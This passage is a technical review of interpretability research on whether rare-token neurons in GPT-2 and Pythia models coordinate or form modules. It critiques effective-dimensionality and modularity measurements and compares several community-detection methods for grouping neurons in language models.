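Whatever lowers the May values affects random neurons nearly as much as rare-token neurons. If those values are all percentages, the random group in Pythia-410M falls 63 percentage points short of 100, and the rare-token groups fall only another 4 to 5 points below it. Across the five models, between 4 and 13 per cent of the rare-token neurons' total shortfall is specific to them. The September values look less affected by this problem, because their random groups are mostly close to the 0.95 expected of independent neurons.

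The size of the reduction also doesn't track the correlations well. The boosting group in GPT-2 Small has the largest reduction in the May table, 8 points, but the same mean correlation as the random group. Both rare-token groups in GPT-2 Large have a lower dimension than the random group despite their lower mean correlation. Within Pythia, however, larger correlations tend to go with larger reductions, so the case for coordination is stronger there than in GPT-2.

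Weak uniform correlation barely changes the threshold dimension, so it doesn't explain the September values. A ratio of 0.72 requires many directions with almost no variance, which could come from nearly silent neurons or from subsets of neurons whose activations closely track one another. Only the second would count as coordination, and the published ratios are consistent with either.

### Controls and uncertainty

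Both papers use a group of random neurons as the main control. For the correlations, Liu and colleagues also compared two random groups with each other, which shows how much correlation to expect between neurons chosen without regard to rare tokens. They did not report dimension ratios for the other definitions of a rare token that they tried in September.

Neither paper describes standardising the activations or shuffling them across tokens, and neither matches the random neurons to the selected ones on variance or firing rate. Without these controls, the published values cannot distinguish coordination from unequal variances.

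The September dimension ratios come without error bars, p-values or the number of random groups used for each average. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu used 100 random groups only to test for modules and did not report effective dimensionality. Measuring the effective dimensionality of each group in a similar set would show how often a random group scores as low as the rare-token neurons.

A small token sample probably did not cause the low May values. *No Clustering, No Routing* used 1,000 contexts to compute correlations. If the May measurements had used only 1,000 independent rows, chance correlations would have lowered the participation ratio of 50 independent neurons from 50 to about 48. Rows from the same passages would carry less information, but this is unlikely to lower the ratio to 33 per cent.

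### The authors' interpretation and later work

Liu and colleagues interpret the lower dimension as a sign that rare-token neurons have learned to coordinate their responses in a way that improves the prediction of rare tokens. The dimension was lower in all eight models, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the models were independent and a lower or higher value were equally likely in each.

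This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, even though the models in each family are not really independent of one another. A bias in the method could still explain it. If ablation picks out neurons with unusually unequal variances, it should do so in most models, and their effective dimensionality would be consistently lower without any coordination. Liu and colleagues also write that the neurons tend to activate together, but effective dimensionality can't establish this, because neurons that oppose one another lower it too. Their conference abstract repeats the claim of reduced effective dimensionality but gives no figures.

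As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these measurements or a public review of the papers. In the closest later study, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared Pythia circuits and found no reliable sign of different computations for rare and common tokens. They checked their method on small transformers they had trained to follow two different rules, and it detected the difference. But they did not examine individual neurons or measure dimensionality, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the values above.

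Work on newer models has so far examined how they represent token frequencies rather than how their rare-token neurons coordinate. *The Direction of Ignorance* studies this representation in the final hidden state of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. The direction that represents frequency is spread over many coordinates, although the ten largest hold 52 to 86 per cent of it in Gemma and Qwen, compared with 15 to 34 per cent in Llama and Pythia. If rare-token neurons respond to the same signal, their coordination might also differ between model families, so results from GPT-2 and Pythia may not carry over to other models.

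Recomputing the original values should be fairly easy. The Pythia models and their training data are public, and Liu and colleagues say they have released the September paper's code in an anonymous repository. Anyone replicating the work could start by publishing the variances and eigenvalues of that paper's neuron groups, which would show how much of the reduction comes from quiet neurons.

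## Testing whether the neurons form discrete modules

Liu and her co-authors conclude that rare-token neurons are coordinated but do not form modules. Low effective dimensionality cannot support the claim that there are no modules, because a group of neurons with modules can have the same effective dimensionality as a group without them.

### The same dimension from one group or twenty clusters

Suppose that $N$ neurons with equal variances form equal clusters of $n$ neurons, with correlation $r$ inside each cluster and none between clusters. Mazzucato and colleagues derived the participation ratio for this case:

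$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\,r^2}.$$

When the neurons have equal variances, the participation ratio depends only on the average squared correlation. Here each neuron has a squared correlation of $r^2$ with $n-1$ others and zero with the rest. For 80 neurons, three very different arrangements give a participation ratio of 60.

| Arrangement | Correlation inside a cluster | Mean correlation over all pairs | Threshold dimension (95%) | Largest eigenvalues |
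|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 80 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 76 | One of 6.1 |
| Eight clusters of ten | 0.19 | 0.022 | 76 | Eight of 2.7 |
| Twenty clusters of four | 0.33 | 0.013 | 74 | Twenty of 2.0 |

The threshold dimension hardly separates them either. The full list of eigenvalues does differ, but that doesn't prove there are modules, because twenty signals that each spread over all 80 neurons could produce the same eigenvalues as twenty separate clusters. Finding modules requires knowing which neurons correlate with each other.

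In their September paper, Liu and colleagues assume that modules would make neurons "largely independent" within localised groups. Setting $r$ to zero in the formula gives the full dimension of 80, but it also leaves the neurons in a module unconnected. A paragraph later, they expect modules to consist of strongly interconnected neurons, with connection measured by the mutual information between activations. These two predictions contradict each other, because neurons that activate independently have no mutual information.

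A weaker version of the premise is correct. Dividing a group into more clusters raises its dimension if the correlation inside clusters stays fixed. At a correlation of 0.3, 80 neurons have a participation ratio of 9.9 as one group, 44 as eight clusters and 63 as twenty. Mazzucato and colleagues found that, for very large groups, clustering multiplies the upper limit on the dimension by the number of clusters. But the dimension stays below that of independent neurons.

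The comparison reverses if the mean correlation over all pairs is held fixed instead. The 50 boosting neurons of Pythia-410M have a mean correlation of 0.036. If all pairs were equally correlated, the participation ratio would be 94 per cent of the group size. If the neurons formed ten clusters of five with the same overall mean, the correlation inside each cluster would be 0.44 and the participation ratio would be only 56 per cent of the group size. A low dimension with a weak mean correlation is therefore, if anything, a reason to look for modules, although unequal variances can produce the same combination.

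Measuring the dimension of larger and larger subsets doesn't reveal modules either, unless the researcher already knows which neurons belong to which module. Mazzucato and colleagues simulated a network of 30 clusters, with a median correlation of 0.92 between neurons in the same cluster. When they drew one neuron from each cluster in turn, the dimension rose steadily up to 30 neurons and then almost stopped rising. When they drew neurons at random, the rise slowed gradually, much as it does in a network without clusters.

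### Scoring a division of a graph

A more direct test is to treat the neurons as nodes of a graph, with each link weighted by how closely the two neurons' activations are related. Modularity, $Q$, scores a proposed division of this graph into communities. It is the share of total link weight that falls inside communities, minus the share expected if links were placed at random while each node kept its total link weight.

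Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why the score needs a chance term. A search that only tried to minimise the links between communities would put all nodes into one community, which leaves no links between communities but reveals nothing. For weighted graphs, Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, give a formula that is equivalent to

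$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{W_c}{m} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $W_c$ is the total weight of the links inside community $c$, $K_c$ is the sum of its nodes' total link weights (so a link inside the community counts twice), and $m$ is the total weight of all links in the graph.

In a graph of six neurons, A to F, suppose that A, B and C are all linked to one another, as are D, E and F, and that one more link joins C and D. All seven links have weight 1. If each triangle is a community, six of the seven links fall inside communities, a share of 0.857. Each triangle has half of all link ends, so the share expected by chance is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and $Q$ is $0.857 - 0.5 = 0.357$. If all six neurons form one community, the actual and expected shares are both 1, so $Q$ is 0. If each neuron is its own community, no links fall inside communities, and $Q$ is −0.17.

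The highest possible score depends on the number of communities. For $k$ equal communities with no links between them, $Q$ is $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.5 for two communities. In the 80-neuron example, the single diffuse group would score 0, the eight clusters 0.875 and the twenty clusters 0.95. The graph can therefore distinguish arrangements that the participation ratio cannot, at least when the researcher knows the correlations exactly.

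### From activations to communities

The test has six steps:

1. Choose the neurons that will be the nodes.
2. Compute a weight for every pair of neurons from the activation matrix.
3. Decide whether to keep all links or only those above a threshold.
4. Search for the division with the highest $Q$.
5. Repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result.
6. Do the same for random control groups and for shuffled activations, and compare the scores.

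The second and third steps have a large effect on the score. Suppose six neurons form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.3 within the groups and 0.08 between them. If the links are the correlations themselves, the correct division scores 0.21. If the researcher drops all links below 0.1, it scores 0.50. If the links are mutual information and the activity is normally distributed, it scores 0.41, because mutual information is then roughly half the squared correlation, so weak links count for much less. Scores from graphs with different kinds of links are therefore not comparable.

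Estimates of mutual information are also biased upward. Researchers usually estimate it by sorting each neuron's activations into bins. With $b$ bins per neuron and $T$ independent tokens, the estimate for two unrelated neurons is about $(b-1)^2/2T$ instead of zero. With ten bins, this bias is as large as the mutual information of two neurons with a correlation of 0.06 for 25,088 tokens, or 0.45 for 360 tokens. The bias adds a similar amount to every link, which makes the graph more uniform and lowers $Q$.

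The rare-token papers run this search with the Louvain method, which Blondel and colleagues introduced in 2008. It starts with every node in its own community. It then takes the nodes one at a time and moves each to the neighbouring community where the move raises $Q$ most, or leaves it in place if no move helps. When no single move raises $Q$, the method merges each community into one node, adds up the links between communities and starts again on the smaller graph. It stops when a round fails to raise $Q$. The result depends on the order in which it takes the nodes, so researchers repeat the search.

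Louvain can miss modules when many links run between them. Blondel and colleagues tested it on graphs of 128 nodes, about the size of a large plateau, divided into four equal communities. It placed 98 per cent of the nodes correctly when each node had on average 6 of its 16 links to other communities, but only 67 per cent when each had 8.

Maximising modularity can also merge small modules. In another test, 30 clusters of five nodes formed a ring, with single links between neighbouring clusters. Joining the clusters in pairs gives the highest $Q$, 0.888, compared with 0.876 for the natural division into 30. Louvain's first round still found the 30 clusters, so the divisions from early rounds are worth inspecting as well as the final one.

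The opposite error, finding communities where none exist, is at least as common. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023), in a review of the method, warn that maximising modularity finds communities even in random graphs. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, attribute this to chance irregularities in the graphs, which can be divided in so many ways that the search can find a division that fits those irregularities.

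Sparse graphs are the most affected. According to *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane* (2021), a large random graph with three links per node almost certainly has a modularity above two thirds, and the score falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of links per node.

No fixed value of $Q$ therefore proves that a graph has modules. *When are networks truly modular?* recommends comparing the graph's $Q$ with that of a randomised graph whose nodes have the same numbers of links. For neurons, shuffling the activations by passage and rebuilding the graph serves the same purpose. This comparison shows whether the selected neurons have any modules, and a second comparison, with random groups of neurons from the same layer, shows whether they are more modular than usual. If the whole layer consisted of modules, rare-token neurons could have clear modules and still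 score no higher than random groups.

Noise can also make real modules look weak. Suppose neurons in the same cluster of ten have a correlation of 0.19, and the researcher records all eight clusters in 1,000 independent contexts. Neurons in different clusters will still correlate by chance, with an average absolute value of about 0.025. These correlations are small, but each neuron has 70 links to other clusters and only 9 within its own. If the researcher keeps all links and weights them by absolute correlation, the correct division scores about 0.37, compared with 0.875 without noise.

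### The published scores

The May paper already included a test for clusters. Liu and colleagues defined the distance between two neurons as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, grouped the neurons by hierarchical clustering and counted the clusters at a distance of 0.5. They did not report the counts. They planned to treat more clusters as a sign of greater modularity, but 50 independent neurons, which have no modules, would give 50 clusters, the largest number possible.

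In *No Clustering, No Routing*, published in August, Liu used signed correlations over 1,000 contexts and dropped links with an absolute value below 0.1. Liu ran Louvain 100 times on each graph, kept the highest score and drew 100 random groups of the same size for comparison. The plateau neurons came in two groups, excitatory and inhibitory, which are presumably the boosting and suppressing neurons of the May paper.

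| Model | Group | Modularity | Number of communities | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Excitatory | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-410M | Inhibitory | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-410M | Random | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 1.9 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | Excitatory | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 XL | Inhibitory | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 2.2 | – |

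A second method, spectral clustering, gave 0.08 for plateau neurons and 0.07 for random ones (p = 0.41). The conference abstract's phrase "without topological modularity" is based on the August scores.

The threshold makes these scores hard to interpret. In the May paper, the mean correlations within rare-token groups were between 0.004 and 0.052, well below the threshold of 0.1. Unless the August neurons were much more strongly correlated, the threshold removed most of the links. Liu does not report how many remained. A low score can come from a graph with nearly all its links or from one with hardly any, since a graph with a single link also scores 0. The threshold would also delete every link in the diffuse group of 80 neurons with a correlation of 0.065.

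The formula for signed links also lets a few negative correlations just beyond the threshold change the result considerably. It scores the positive and negative links separately, dividing each score by the total weight of its own links, and then subtracts the negative links' score from the positive links' score. For example, two separate triangles of positive links score 0.5, and adding one negative link between them raises the score to 1, however weak that link is.

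In September, Liu and colleagues weighted the links by mutual information and did not mention a threshold. All the scores were much higher, including those of the random groups.

| Model | Rare-token neurons | Random neurons | Average community size (rare-token / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.15 | 8.3 / 6.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 (significant) | 0.18 | 7.3 / 8.3 |
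| GPT-2 Large | 0.31 | 0.19 | 15.0 / 10.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.27 | 0.18 | 6.6 / 4.1 |

A modularity score of 0.39 is not low for a group of this size. If the plateau of Pythia-1B contains 1 per cent of its layer, or about 82 neurons, then Louvain found roughly eight communities of ten neurons. If these were equal in size, a score of 0.39 would mean that about half of the link weight fell within communities, compared with about 12 per cent expected by chance.

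It is also unclear which models some of these scores belong to. The paper's table lists the first two as Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, but the text gives the same scores for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The table is more likely to be right, because the paper's other tables list the same five models. If the text is right, the September paper directly contradicts the August one, since Pythia-410M would have a score of 0.38 against 0.15 for random neurons in September and no difference in August. GPT-2 XL is the only model that both papers certainly include, and its difference was between −0.02 and 0.02 in August and 0.09 in September.

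### What a non-significant difference can show

Liu and colleagues find a significant difference in modularity (p < 0.01) only in Pythia-2.8B, call the pattern inconsistent and conclude that rare-token neurons are distributed rather than clustered. I don't think the scores support this. The rare-token neurons have higher modularity in all five models, which would happen by chance once in 32 times if the models were independent and either direction were equally likely. They present lower effective dimensionality in the same five models as a consistent finding, without reporting a significance test for any of them.

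A non-significant difference shows that modules are absent only if the test was precise enough to detect them. In Pythia-1.4B, the neurons' modularity exceeds that of random neurons by 0.23, which is not significant, but the smaller difference of 0.16 in Pythia-2.8B is significant. The measurement in Pythia-1.4B must therefore have been much less precise. It could not distinguish a modularity two and a half times that of random neurons from chance. The paper doesn't report the spread of the random scores, the number of random groups or the type of test, so readers can't tell why the measurement was so imprecise.

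The August results are more informative because Liu reports the spread. If the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations, a plateau group in Pythia-410M would need a score of about 0.11 to exceed 95 per cent of random groups. The results are therefore evidence against strong modularity of the kind this graph can detect, but the test would have missed even a group that scored twice the random average.

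The p-values add little. Liu compared distributions of scores, but each model has only one excitatory and one inhibitory group, so the repeated scores for a plateau group presumably come from resampling the same neurons. Reporting each plateau group's rank among the 100 random groups would be simpler and more reliable.

Planting artificial modules in the data would show how weak a module the test can detect. A researcher can shuffle the activations, add a common signal to several sets of ten neurons and run the procedure on the result. Varying the signal's strength gives the smallest correlation at which the procedure reliably finds the modules. A null result on the real data then rules out modules with correlations above that level.

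### A single module scores zero

A more basic problem with both papers is that their graphs contain only the rare-token neurons, so $Q$ measures whether those neurons divide into smaller communities. But the modular hypothesis is that these neurons together form a module, separate from the rest of the layer. As Newman points out, an undivided network has a modularity of zero. If the rare-token neurons were a single module with tight, uniform connections, the test would give the lowest possible score, and the authors would take that as evidence against modules.

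The correlations in the May paper are better evidence on this point, although Liu and colleagues did not use them to test for modules. In all five models, rare-token neurons correlate more strongly with one another than with random neurons, which fits the usual definition of a module.

The neurons' weights show the same pattern. In Pythia-410M, the average cosine similarity of the weight vectors is 0.11 to 0.13 within and between the two rare-token groups, and about −0.04 between rare-token and random neurons. The signs are the same in the other four models. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they used input or output weights.

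The modularity $Q$ depends on which neurons are included in the graph. Suppose the graph contains the 50 boosting neurons of Pythia-410M and 50 random ones, and every pair has exactly the mean correlation reported for its type of pair. Dividing this graph into boosting and random neurons gives a $Q$ of 0.16, while a graph of the boosting neurons alone gives 0.

This is still weak evidence for a module. The correlations are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them. Selecting neurons by ablation can also favour those that respond to the same tokens, which is enough to make them correlated. In the GPT-2 models, some random groups are as strongly correlated as the rare-token groups.

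A proper test would build the graph from the whole final layer, run Louvain without marking the rare-token neurons, and then check whether those neurons share communities more often than chance allows. The final layer of Pythia-410M has about 8.4 million pairs of neurons, which Louvain can handle, since in 2008 it divided a web graph with a billion links in 152 minutes. The test should also repeat the check with neurons that are influential on common tokens, to see whether any influential group clusters this way.

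### Attention routing

The other evidence against modules comes from attention. Unlike a mixture-of-experts network, an ordinary transformer has no router, and every neuron in an MLP layer processes every token. Liu and her co-authors reason that if rare-token neurons formed a module, particular attention heads would have to send it information.

They first compared how attention is distributed for rare and common tokens. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a head divides its attention among the earlier tokens. It is 0 if every token gets the same weight and close to 1 if one token gets nearly all the weight. The average was 0.34 ± 0.05 for rare tokens and 0.32 ± 0.04 for common ones (p = 0.43), and the attention patterns for the two kinds of token had a correlation of 0.89 ± 0.07.

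The August and September papers report these figures identically to the last digit, but they describe different set-ups. They define rare tokens differently and list mostly different models. In September, Liu and colleagues say they studied the final two layers, while the August paper names layers 20 to 30 for its ablations. Layers 20 to 30 are near the middle of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and Pythia-410M has only 24 layers, too few to include that whole range. It is therefore unclear which models and layers the figures describe.

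Attention weights are also the wrong place to look for a module in an MLP layer. They determine which earlier tokens a head takes information from. The head adds its output to the residual stream, where every neuron in the following MLP layer can use it, and each neuron's response depends on its own input weights. A group of neurons with similar input weights could therefore act as a module without any special head, because they would all respond to the same direction in the stream.

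The second test removed attention heads and measured how much the activations of the plateau neurons changed. These are the August results from Liu.

| Removed | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential head | −7.8% ± 2.3 | −8.2% ± 2.1 |
| Random head | −7.1% ± 2.9 | −7.4% ± 3.2 |
| All heads in a layer | −42.1% ± 5.2 | −45.3% ± 4.7 |
| Component other than attention | −1.3% ± 1.6 | −1.1% ± 1.8 |

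The single-head results count against one dominant pathway, but comparing the 7.1 per cent effect of removing one head with the 42.1 per cent effect of removing them all doesn't show how many heads supply the neurons. Pythia-410M has 16 heads per layer, and 16 effects of 7.1 per cent would total 114 per cent, far more than Liu measured for all the heads together. The formula counts each change as positive, so changes in opposite directions add up when heads are removed one at a time, but they may cancel when several are removed together.

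The September ablations are less reliable. Removing the selected head gave values of 0.28 to 0.34 across the five models, and removing a random head gave 0.32 to 0.37. The random head had the larger effect in every model, which shouldn't happen if Liu and colleagues chose the selected head for its influence on the same neurons. They describe the single-head values as effect sizes but the values for removing all heads, −0.45 to −0.50, as percentage drops, so the two are not comparable. If the single-head values were also percentages, one head would account for about two thirds of the whole layer's effect.

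Neither paper reports how removing a head affects other neurons in the same MLP layer, and without that comparison the test can't identify a dedicated pathway. If removing a head lowers the activations of both rare-token neurons and random neurons by 7 per cent, the head contributes to the whole layer. If the drop is 7 per cent for rare-token neurons but only 1 per cent for random ones, the head affects rare-token neurons in particular, even though the effect is still small.

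## Methods that search for neuron groups directly

Effective dimensionality describes a group of neurons that the researcher has already chosen. Other methods search a layer or a whole model for groups. They define a link between two units, look for sets of strongly linked units and then test those sets. The methods differ most in what counts as a link, and this largely determines whether they find modules. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, an exploratory 2022 study of Meta's OPT models, found no strong evidence for or against modularity and warned that results can depend on how researchers define it.

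### Links from similar activation

The simplest approach groups neurons that are active on the same texts. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to all layers of three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using instructions from seven categories, including coding, mathematics and translation. Each entry of the activation matrix $A$ is one neuron's average absolute activation over one text, standardised per neuron.

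The method divides the neurons into $K$ sets $U_k$ and the texts into $K$ sets $S_k$ at the same time. Each pair of sets is a module. The best division maximises the product of two scores:

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)}.$$

The score $\xi$ is the average activation of neurons on their own module's texts. The score $B$ is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, which penalises small modules heavily. Two modules of size 100 give a $B$ of 100, while modules of size 199 and 1 give about 2. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It then moves each neuron to the module where it raises the product $\xi B$ most, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

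In Qwen2.5-7B with ten modules, $\xi$ was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for k-means, a standard clustering method. Yu and colleagues also averaged the activations in each module and trained a linear classifier to predict a text's category from the ten averages. The classifier was right 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent using groups from the best of five standard clustering methods. The small margin suggests that many ways of grouping neurons preserve this information, and ten random groups would have been a useful comparison.

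These results don't show that the model consists of modules. The algorithm puts every neuron into exactly one of $K$ modules, with $K$ fixed in advance, so it would return $K$ modules even for a model that had none. The main experiments don't include ablations or shuffled activations.

The division is also fairly weak. If the ten modules are equal in size, a $\xi$ of 0.70 means that a typical neuron is 0.7 standard deviations more active than usual on its own module's texts. This difference accounts for $\xi^2/(K-1)$, or about 5 per cent, of the variance in the neuron's activity across texts, where $K$ is the number of modules. The share is also about 5 per cent with 5, 15 or 20 modules, although $\xi$ rises from 0.45 with 5 modules to 1.01 with 20. A higher $\xi$ with more modules is therefore not evidence that a finer division fits better.

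Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, also linked units by similar activation, but their units were features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features out of many thousands. They used existing autoencoders for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer. A typical prompt consists of three example sentences about capital cities, followed by "The capital city of China is". For each prompt, the method has four steps:

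1. Keep the features that are among the five most active in their layer on at least one token.
2. Link two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop features that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large corpus.
4. Treat each connected set of the remaining features as a component.

A correlation of 0.9 is easier to reach than it seems because the prompts are so short. Two features that fire only on the word "China" in a prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they behave differently in other texts. The residual stream also carries information from layer to layer, so a chain of linked features may be a single signal that each layer's autoencoder detects again.

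The interventions are stronger evidence. Deng and colleagues ablated the component for one concept or relation and amplified the component for another. When they replaced the China component with the Nigeria component, the model's probability of answering "English" to a question about China's language was 71 per cent. The table shows how often such replacements produced the intended answer.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
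|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The evidence for modules is good for country facts but poor for verbs, where switching the relation to synonyms, antonyms or past tense never worked. The researchers also chose some components by hand. For countries, they looked at which tokens became likely after ablation, and for the other two tasks they merged several components that seemed relevant. The success rates therefore show that useful sets of features exist, but not that the graph alone can find them.

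A module of features need not be a module of neurons, because a single feature can depend on many neurons. But searching neurons directly may lose little. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

### Links from influence on the same predictions

Attribution estimates how much each part of a model contributed to a particular output. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used attribution to link neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They searched Llama-3.1-8B with ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about 500,000 from smaller sources such as code and quiz questions.

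For each prompt $x$, they scored neuron $i$ at the last token by

$$\left|\,a_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y \mid x)}{\partial a_i}\right|,$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's most likely next token. The score approximates how much the log-probability of $\hat y$ would change if the activation dropped to zero. It resembles the approximate ranking score for rare-token neurons, except that mean ablation moves the activation to its average instead.

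For each prompt, the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer count as influential. Two neurons get a link if they are influential together far more often than expected from their individual frequencies. For example, two neurons that are each influential on 10,000 of ten million prompts would be influential together on about 10 by chance. If they are influential together on 200, the excess is about 60 standard deviations, so their link has a weight of about 60. The method drops links with weights below 8.

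The Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, then divides the graph into communities. It uses a score with an adjustable resolution instead of the modularity $Q$. The resolution roughly sets how strong the average link inside a community must be. The two neurons in the example would stay together at a resolution of 32 but not at 64. Shilov and colleagues pooled the results of six resolutions, from 32 to 1,024, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

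They tested the communities on millions of new prompts by setting activations to zero at the last token. They measured the effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the predicted distribution stays the same and grows as it changes. A community explains a prompt if, for some set of its layers, it passes three tests:

- Removing the community's neurons in those layers changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
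- Removing all MLP neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Removing everything in those layers except the community and the always-on neurons changes it by at most 0.2.

One community of six neurons in six different layers makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only the six neurons and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. The six can largely replace one another, since dropping any one from this reduced set left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. In a community that copies names from the context, dropping one particular neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

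A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities that the method found into classes by function. The largest classes were completion of common phrases (42 per cent) and suppression of particular tokens (20 per cent). Only 3 per cent of the sorted communities dealt with grammar, but these covered 15 per cent of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. Shilov and colleagues treat these labels as illustrative.

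For 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, one of the communities accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7 per cent for at least four layers and 3.3 per cent for at least twelve.

The main control swapped neurons at random between communities while preserving each community's size and layers and each neuron's frequency. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the real communities explained 9.9 per cent of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9 per cent, so correct grouping matters a great deal. Some shuffled communities still pass by chance, because they can contain a neuron that matters for a prompt and there are many communities and layer sets to try.

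### Links from a joint effect

Two neurons have a joint effect if removing both changes the output by more or less than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) searched for groups with such effects in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B that they had fine-tuned to score how well a document matches a search query. The fine-tuning changed only the MLPs in layers 7 to 14. They ablated neurons by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning, so the groups reflect what fine-tuning added rather than how the original models were organised.

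The method is named after hedonic games, in which players rank the groups they could join. It scores pairs of neurons, samples 800,000 candidate groups of 2 to 10 neurons and lists each neuron's three best partners. It then extracts a coalition, a set in which every neuron's listed partners are also members, and repeats the process on the remaining neurons. It found about 500 coalitions of at least two neurons in each layer.

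Chowdhury and colleagues used two scores for pairs. One multiplies the correlation of the two activations by the dissimilarity of the output vectors, so it favours neurons that are active together but write different things. The other is the joint effect,

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s - s_{-i} - s_{-j} + s_{-ij}\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the model's score for a document and the subscripts show which neurons are missing.

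As described, the joint-effect score $I_{ij}$ should be exactly zero for every pair of neurons in a layer. The paper reads $s$ immediately after the layer, as a weighted sum of the residual stream. Each neuron adds its own term to that stream, so removing neuron $i$ changes $s$ by the same amount whether or not neuron $j$ is present. The reported values are not zero, so the calculation must have included a step that the description omits, such as normalisation before the readout. The formula in the main text also has the opposite sign from the one in the appendix, so it is unclear whether a positive value means that an effect requires both neurons or that either one is enough to produce it.

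The reported averages were 0.09 to 0.16 for the coalitions, about 0 for random groups and −0.13 to −0.23 for k-means clusters of neurons with similar activations. The coalitions and the clusters fall on opposite sides of random groups, whatever the sign means. The comparison favors the coalitions, because the algorithm selected them for almost the same quantity.

Ablating whole groups on new queries gives better evidence. Removing a coalition based on joint effects lowered ranking quality by 0.14 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was 0.09 to 0.10 for coalitions based on the correlation score, 0.03 to 0.04 for clusters, and 0.01 to 0.02 for random groups with the same size distribution.

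Few coalitions persisted from one layer to the next. Because each layer has different neurons, Chowdhury and colleagues counted a coalition as persisting if it sent most of its output to a single coalition in the next layer and supplied most of that coalition's input, with a threshold of 0.7 for both shares. They estimated these flows from weights and average activations. Across the tasks and models, 1 to 12 per cent of coalitions persisted, 17 to 51 per cent split, 47 to 78 per cent vanished, and almost none merged.

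They conclude that later MLP layers mostly filter and refine features. But their threshold makes persistence rare almost by definition, because a coalition that spreads its output over several of the next layer's 500 coalitions cannot meet it. The researchers acknowledge that a coalition that "vanishes" may still affect much later layers through the residual stream. The low figures mean that coalitions rarely form chains of matching pairs, but modules could still exist within single layers or skip layers.

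### Distributed by one criterion, modular by another

| Method | Units | What links two units | Test of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Neurons in all layers | Activity on the same set of texts | Predicting a text's category |
| Deng and colleagues | Autoencoder features | Activity on the same tokens of a prompt | Ablation and amplification |
| Shilov and colleagues | Neurons in 30 of 32 layers | Influence on the same predictions | Removing the group, or everything else |
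| Chowdhury and colleagues | Neurons in one layer at a time | A joint effect, or correlated activity with different outputs | Ablation on new queries |

These criteria can group the same neurons differently. Suppose neurons A and B fire on French text and C and D on legal text, while A and C promote capitalised words and B and D promote punctuation. Grouping by similar activation pairs A with B and C with D, while grouping by similar output pairs A with C and B with D. Grouping by influence on the same predictions puts A and B together only if both influence predictions on the same French prompts.

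A larger example shows how one layer can look both distributed and modular. Suppose 100 neurons all follow one common signal equally, so their activation graph has no communities and $Q$ is 0. Their output vectors form ten sets of ten, each set affects a different group of tokens, and on any prompt only one of those groups contains plausible next tokens. Only the ten neurons that affect that group influence the prediction. A graph of shared influence would therefore have ten communities and a $Q$ of 0.9. The activations are the same in both graphs, which differ only because the second accounts for how sensitive the prediction is to each neuron.

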